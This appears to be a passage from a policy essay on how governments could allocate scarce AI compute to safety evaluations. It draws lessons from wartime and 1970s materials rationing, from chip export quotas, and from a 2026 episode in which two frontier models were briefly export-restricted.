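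The oil allocation also had some success. Independent fuel dealers had long bought whatever large refiners had left over. When refining capacity ran short in 1972 and early 1973, many dealers without long-term contracts couldn't get enough fuel. The allocation law gave them a claim to supply, and Zarb credited it with preserving their position through the worst of the embargo. Safety labs that rent leftover machines are in much the same situation.

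William Nordhaus, another economist who discussed Verleger's paper, argued that a temporary rush for oil on the open market in an emergency could raise its price permanently, because producing countries seemed to treat high market prices as a reason to raise their own. Robert Hall disagreed that American policy had changed longer-run prices.

For compute, the damage would more likely come from fixed budgets. If a shortage raises rental prices by half, a grant that would have paid for 72,000 accelerator-hours pays for only 48,000, and the lab may have to drop an experiment that can't run on a third less compute. Priority helps most when a lab can't get a larger grant in time.

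### Who would wait for compute

How much a compute reserve hurts other users depends on its size and on how the provider divides what is left. The table below uses three simple cases. In the first, the new safety work joins the single-machine queue described earlier, which is already at 90% load. In the second, rents rise until demand fits the remaining supply, as in the earlier example of 1,000 units at a price of 2. In the third, a provider has 80% of its machines on long contracts with large companies and takes all the machines for the reserve from its short-term renters.

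| Share taken for new safety work | Wait for ordinary jobs (was 9 job-lengths) | Price for other users (was 2) | Machines lost by short-term renters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.2 | 2.08 | 5% |
| 5% | 20 | 2.40 | 25% |
| 20% | Grows without limit | 3.60 | 100% |

With a 1% reserve, hardly anyone except the short-term renters would notice. At 5%, the wait for ordinary jobs more than doubles. The earlier queue figures showed a much smaller delay because they were calculated with the priority jobs already in the queue. At 20%, the total work exceeds what the machine can do, so some users have to give up. Real clusters with many interchangeable machines would handle the load better, but delays would still grow faster than the reserve.

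Small firms and universities would probably lose access first in most cases. A provider that must free 1,000 scattered accelerators can end short rentals more easily than it can break a contract with a customer that rents 10,000. The Defense Production Act protects the provider from damages in either case, but the provider still wants the large customer to renew. If rental prices rise instead, the users with the smallest budgets drop out.

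The Tepezza case shows that this isn't always so. Horizon had a contract and a drug with $820 million in annual sales, but it still lost its slots because the vaccine needed that particular factory. Similarly, an evaluation that needs 1,000 tightly connected accelerators may displace a large AI company, since few small renters have a cluster of that kind.

A government could require providers to cut every customer's compute by the same percentage. That would protect small renters, but taking 5% of the machines from a large training run may stop the whole run. The government could also exempt universities, but each exemption would mean deeper cuts for everyone else, as it did for gasoline stations in 1979.

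Shares based on past use would be worse for compute than they were for gasoline, because demand for compute changes much faster. Suppose two start-ups each used 100 units last year. One now needs 400 and the other needs 50. If both are entitled to 90% of last year's amount, the second has 40 units it doesn't need while the first is 310 short. A start-up founded this year gets nothing without a special exception. Letting companies sell their unused shares would correct much of this, though it would reward the companies that had used the most compute in the past.

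### Investment in new data centres

Even a small free reserve can take a large part of the profit from new capacity. Suppose a data centre takes in $100 million a year and has $80 million of costs, nearly all of them fixed. If rents stay the same, a free reserve of 1% cuts its profit from $20 million to $19 million, one of 5% cuts it to $15 million, and one of 20% eliminates it. Rising rents would offset some of the loss in a shortage, but much less of it in a glut like the one investors fear for 2027.

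If the government pays the market rent for its reserve, the owner loses very little. A capped rent would do more harm, especially if the government used its priority only in shortages. Data centre owners count on high rents during shortages to make up for low rents later, and lenders would consider the risk of a cap before financing a new building.

The government could exempt new data centres from the reserve for several years, much as the 1970s rules let oil companies charge more for "new" oil than for "old". For each well, output above a set level counted as new. In November 1978 officials announced a review of those levels. Verleger suspects that some companies then held back old oil, because pumping more might have raised the amount they later had to sell at the lower price. A cloud provider would have a similar reason to rent out fewer hours if officials based its reserve on the hours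 it had rented out the year before.

During the pandemic, agencies combined priority ratings with funding to expand production. The Defense Department reported putting about $3.1 billion into 60 projects to make more medical supplies in the United States. Domestic production of N95 respirators rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million, with the help of private investment. Representatives of three companies told GAO that they wouldn't have expanded without government funding. Expanding the supply of accelerators would take longer, because they depend on memory and packaging plants that are mostly in Asia. But a multi-year contract for 1,000 new accelerators would give a cloud company a reason to order them, so fewer existing customers would have to give up their machines.

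## Dividing supply among allied countries

New accelerators depend on memory and packaging plants in Asia, while most of the companies that design the chips, rent them out and train the strongest models are American. A British or Japanese safety institute therefore relies on suppliers that its government can't compel. Allied governments had the same difficulty with metals, hides and sulphur in the 1940s and 1950s, and responded by agreeing on national shares that had little or no legal force.

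### The Combined Raw Materials Board

Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Raw Materials Board in January 1942, as Japan was cutting the allies off from most of their natural rubber and much of their tin. The board met in Washington and had two members, William Batt for the United States and Sir Clive Baillieu for Britain. By the end of 1945 it had made 457 decisions on about 50 materials.

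Roosevelt worried that the smaller of the 26 allied nations would feel left out, according to the State Department's *United States Minutes*, but the board never added a member. Canada supplied about 95% of the allies' nickel and dealt with the board through a separate joint committee with the United States. Britain and the United States thought including the Soviet Union would make the board less efficient, because the Soviets disclosed almost nothing about their materials or war production. The Soviet Union instead received fixed quantities under separate agreements.

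For each scarce material, the board's staff compared the expected supply with what each country said it needed. Equal percentage cuts rarely worked, because the same use could matter more in one country than another and because both sides tended to overstate their needs. The resulting division could be rough. For shellac, 42 million pounds were left after a fixed amount for the Soviet Union. Britain and the Commonwealth asked for eight million, while the Americans said they needed at least 15 million and could use 40 million. The British suggested giving the Americans 27.5 million, the midpoint of their range. The Americans countered with 30 million and got it, which left a margin of four million pounds.

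The War Production Board describes three ways of dividing a material among countries: giving each country particular sources, fixing quantities, or splitting world supply in a set proportion. The arrangement for Bolivian tin combined the first two. In 1942, Britain got 18,500 tons and the United States got the rest.

The board's charter said that all parts of both governments "shall" carry out its recommendations, but the board had no budget and couldn't buy or sell anything. It relied on national departments to act, so its staff usually got the departments' consent before the board decided. This arrangement worked better in London, where ministers supported the agreement, than in Washington, where some agencies answered to Congress and didn't feel bound by a half-foreign board.

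The worst dispute was over cattle hides. By mid-1943 Britain was running short, partly because ships had sunk, and the combined board's staff proposed giving it 60% of the hides that the two countries bought abroad in August and September. The War Production Board refused. Batt, who was also one of its senior officials, persuaded it to accept the split for August only. The combined board then gave Britain 70% for September and October, and rejected an American appeal for equal shares.

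The two sides resolved this deadlock with a formula. They counted the hides each country's tanneries had processed in its first full calendar year of war, which gave a ratio of 3.5 to 1 in favour of the United States. They divided all hides in that ratio, then subtracted what each country produced itself. For example, if American farms supply 1.7 million hides in a month, British farms 0.1 million and other countries 0.9 million, the total is 2.7 million. The United States is entitled to 2.1 million and Britain to 0.6 million, so the Americans may buy 0.4 million abroad and the British 0.5 million.

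Over two and a half years, the countries divided more than 72 million hides to within half a percentage point of the agreed ratios. They could check each other's purchases through a joint office in Washington, and both governments did their own buying. Outsiders were harder to control, and Mexico bought nearly all of Colombia's exports for two years by paying more than the allies' ceiling price.

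### The International Materials Conference

Raw material prices rose by 60% between the start of the Korean War in June 1950 and January 1951. The United States, Britain and France responded by setting up the International Materials Conference, which lasted until 1953. Each of its committees covered a group of materials and had 11 to 16 member countries. According to a 1952 report for the Council of Europe, the members of each committee accounted for 80–90% of the non-communist world's production and consumption of the materials it covered. Countries without a seat could put their case at a hearing.

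A Central Group of eight countries and two regional organisations oversaw the conference but couldn't overrule its committees. In the Truman Library's *Representation on Central Group* (1951), Secretary of State Dean Acheson considers the group unimportant but warns the British and French ambassadors that the quarrel over its membership threatens the whole project.

The committees collected figures from up to 70 countries and based each country's share on its consumption in an earlier period. They met defence needs first and allowed a small addition for stockpiles. In the first quarter of 1952 the United States received 49% of the copper and Western Europe 37%.

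The committees accepted defence claims without checking them, which rewarded exaggeration. Suppose 100,000 tons are available, defence claims take 20,000, and civilian users consumed 100,000 tons in the base period. Each country then gets 80% of its base-period civilian consumption, so a country that used 10,000 tons gets 8,000. If that country relabels 5,000 tons of civilian demand as defence, every country's civilian share falls to 75%, but its total rises to 12,500 tons. A compute board that filled "safety" requests first, without review, would give applicants the same incentive to relabel other work as safety.

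The British chancellor, Hugh Gaitskell, told Parliament that the committees had "no power except to make recommendations to Governments" (Hansard (1951)). A committee that couldn't agree could send governments a majority report along with the minority's views. *The International Materials Conference* (Holyoake (1952)) reports that nine members of the sulphur committee recommended the 1952 plan to their governments, five passed it on without a recommendation, and Australia and Sweden submitted it but said they couldn't recommend it. Every government eventually accepted the plan, some with reservations. The wool committee never agreed on a plan.

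Chile negotiated an exemption from the scheme for 20% of the copper from its large mines and all the copper from its small ones. The other members presumably preferred a partial commitment from Chile to none.

A share also didn't oblige anyone to sell. Officials called it a "hunting licence", the name American contractors had given their inflated wartime ratings. Some countries had trouble finding the copper and zinc they were entitled to. Sulphur was easier, because most of it came from the United States, which largely followed the committee's plan when it allowed exports. Accelerators are more like sulphur, because American export officials could enforce an agreed division of Nvidia's chips, though they could also ignore it.

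The conference wound down as supplies recovered. By November 1952 it had stopped allocating zinc and newsprint, and the committees for wool, cotton and paper had closed (Hansard (1952)). The conference's effect on prices is unclear. They began to fall around the time it was created, but the Council of Europe report acknowledges other influences.

### Borrowing an American priority rating

The United States has *security-of-supply arrangements* with 18 countries and a similar agreement with Canada. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, says a partner government can request priority for its orders with American companies, and the department can request the same from companies in the partner country.

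Suppose Britain's Ministry of Defence hires a contractor to test whether a new model can break into military networks, and the contractor needs 1,000 accelerators from an American cloud company. The ministry asks the Department of War for help. If the order gets a DO rating, the cloud company has to give it the same priority as a DO-rated order from an American agency.

Britain's commitment is weaker. An American rating has no legal force there, so the department can only ask for priority. Seven of the partner governments have drawn up codes of conduct, and companies that sign agree to make every reasonable effort to put American defence orders first. If a company hasn't signed, the department can ask that country's defence ministry to persuade it.

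The arrangements aren't binding either. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021) points out that a company in a partner country could benefit from American priority and later refuse an American request. It suggests that Congress could suspend an arrangement after an improper refusal.

The list of partners has grown from eight in 2021 and now includes South Korea and Japan. The department could therefore ask SK Hynix or Samsung to hurry a memory order for a defence contract. Taiwan isn't on the list, so no such arrangement covers TSMC's packaging lines. The arrangements cover only defence goods and services, so the UK's AI Security Institute, which belongs to a civilian science department, would probably need the Ministry of Defence to adopt a project before it could benefit.

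### The quotas of the AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule that divided the world into three tiers for the export of advanced AI chips. Buyers based in the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, faced no national cap. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. All other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and 17 of the EU's 27 members, were in the middle tier, and each had a quota.

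Commerce measured the quotas in *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million points from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls.

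There were two main ways around the cap. Orders of up to 26.9 million points per buyer a year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence and didn't count toward it. Companies could also apply for approved status. An approved company with headquarters in the top tier could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, outside that country's cap. Local companies could apply for a separate allowance.

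Poland was in the middle tier. The table shows how four buyers there would have fared, without an agreement to double the quota.

| Buyer | H100s wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University | 1,000 | No licence needed and no quota used |
| Polish cloud company | 30,000 | Needs a licence and uses 60% of the quota |
| A rival that applies later | 30,000 | Can get about 19,900, the rest of the quota |
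| Approved American company with one million worldwide | 70,000 | Allowed outside the quota |

The American company could have put more chips in Poland than all Polish companies without approved status combined. Polish researchers might have rented chips from it, but their government would have had less control over the machines. The small-order exemption suited safety research, since 1,700 H100s running all year provide nearly 15 million accelerator-hours, far more than most outside safety groups could use. The rule mainly restricted countries and companies that wanted large data centres of their own.

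Wartime quotas for metals suggest that setting a separate quota for each kind of chip would be one difficulty in allocating compute. The points system avoided this, but it ignored memory. An H200 scored the same as an H100 even though it has much more memory and runs many large models faster.

The quotas never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It argued that the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Nvidia also lobbied against the rule. Supporters of the rule had wanted to keep the largest clusters in the United States and close partner countries, and to stop chips from reaching China through third countries.

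Since then the United States has mostly negotiated country by country. In November 2025, for example, it allowed one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security conditions. It can tailor such deals to the risk, but they favour governments with money to invest and something to trade. Kenya, which belongs to the international network of government AI safety institutes, has much less to bargain with than Saudi Arabia.

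Controls on China remain, and the Commerce Department has extended them to remote use. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the department's November interim rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries, particularly in South-East Asia. Legitimate researchers may also face more identity checks, since data centres have to know who is behind each account.

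### Serving buyers at home first

The GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers ahead of those in China and other countries of concern. Before exporting advanced AI chips to those countries, a chip maker would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American customers first and that the sale would not delay their unfilled orders. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. It doesn't appear to have passed since, and any pending version will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

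Supporters argued that American start-ups and universities shouldn't wait for chips while rivals of the United States received them. Nvidia replied that the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist, because its sales abroad didn't deprive American customers of anything. Whether that is true depends on the product. An older chip that few Americans want can go to China without delaying anyone, unless it uses the same memory or packaging as a newer one. In that case, each export may mean one fewer new chip for American customers.

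Giving domestic buyers first refusal can amount to an export ban when demand is high enough. In 2026 Nvidia's customers wanted far more chips than it could deliver, so almost any chip would have found a domestic buyer. The biggest beneficiaries would probably have been companies that order chips by the thousand. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic supported the bill. A professor who rents eight accelerators for a week places no order with Nvidia, so the bill would not have given that professor priority.

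Commerce adopted a milder version in January 2026, when it agreed to consider sales of H200s to China. Exporters had to certify that the United States had enough supply, and total sales of a chip to China couldn't exceed half of its U.S. sales.

Neither measure put Americans ahead of allied buyers, but a broader one could. The American government has faced political pressure to favour domestic buyers before. In January 1952, American officials discussed sending scarce steel to Britain. State Department records show that they expected a backlash from American steel users, even though many of those users lacked the copper and aluminium to use it. Because of the expected backlash, the officials wanted British aluminium, copper and tin in return.

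The United States would have a lot to lose if other countries copied a home-first rule. South Korea could tell SK Hynix and Samsung to serve Korean buyers first, and Taiwan could do the same with TSMC's packaging. China reportedly already directs its best domestic chip production to Huawei. The EU's Chips Act allows some retaliation in a crisis.

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's newest models

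Allied researchers can lose access to US models even if they have all the chips they need. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export restrictions on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS NewsHour that Amazon's chief executive had told the White House that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user, including Americans.

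Anthropic argued that other models, some of them freely downloadable, could do the same things. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed a letter saying that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. The government published few details, so outsiders couldn't judge how serious the danger was. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

A 19-day interruption is long for an evaluation. The 500-attempt hacking test described earlier can be finished in about a week, so an institute could have lost its whole testing period. The order also interrupted work that could have helped settle the dispute, since an independent evaluator could have compared Fable 5 with the other models. Some government institutes may have kept private access, but a university in Tokyo or Toronto that paid for ordinary usage would have had none.

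Owning accelerators would have let a lab continue work on openly released models, though it would not have helped with these two closed ones. Britain's Isambard-AI is useful for that reason, although it too runs on Nvidia chips and would eventually need American parts or replacements.

### A shared reserve for evaluations

Allied governments could pool some compute for evaluations. Suppose five governments each keep 500 accelerators that normally do ordinary research but can switch to an urgent test within a day. At the late-November H200 rent, 500 accelerators cost about $29 million a year, but joining would cost each government much less because it would lose the use of its machines only during tests.

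A test that needed 1,000 accelerators for ten days could be split between two sites if it consisted of many separate attempts. If one government withdrew, 2,000 accelerators would remain. No site could host a test that involved training a large model on 1,000 closely connected accelerators, so at least one member would have to offer a bigger cluster.

The older boards offer some guidance on how to run such a pool. Members should promise machine time at named sites, because a right to buy time doesn't guarantee that any will be available. They would have to disclose their capacity and how they had used it, as the wartime board required. A small committee could decide quickly on urgent tests and hear requests from countries without a seat, such as Kenya.

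Dividing the hours would be harder. The hides formula subtracted each country's domestic production, which was fair because nobody raises cattle mainly for their hides. With compute, it would penalise any member that built a bigger cluster for its own institute. Members could instead receive most of the hours in proportion to their contributions and reserve perhaps a fifth for urgent tests from any country.

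Allied governments would also disagree about what to test. The American government might object to foreign officials probing an American company's unreleased model, and European governments might feel the same about models from Mistral, the French developer. If each government could refuse the use of its own machines but not anyone else's, one objection would not stop a test. An exemption similarly kept Chile in the copper scheme.

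Such a reserve could work for openly released models, and it wouldn't need many machines. For closed models, it would need the developers' cooperation and the US government's permission. A developer could load its model onto a secure allied cluster, but it would be risking its most valuable property and might need an export licence. Giving evaluators a protected allowance of usage on the developer's own machines would be simpler.

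Commerce could make that allowance more dependable by granting named institutes a standing licence that stays valid when the department restricts a model for everyone else. The institutes would already have passed security checks, and they could help find out whether the restriction was justified. But the government could still revoke the licence, so allies' access would be more secure if they also had something to offer in return, such as test results that American agencies rely on, priority for American orders of memory chips, or time on their own clusters when American ones are full.
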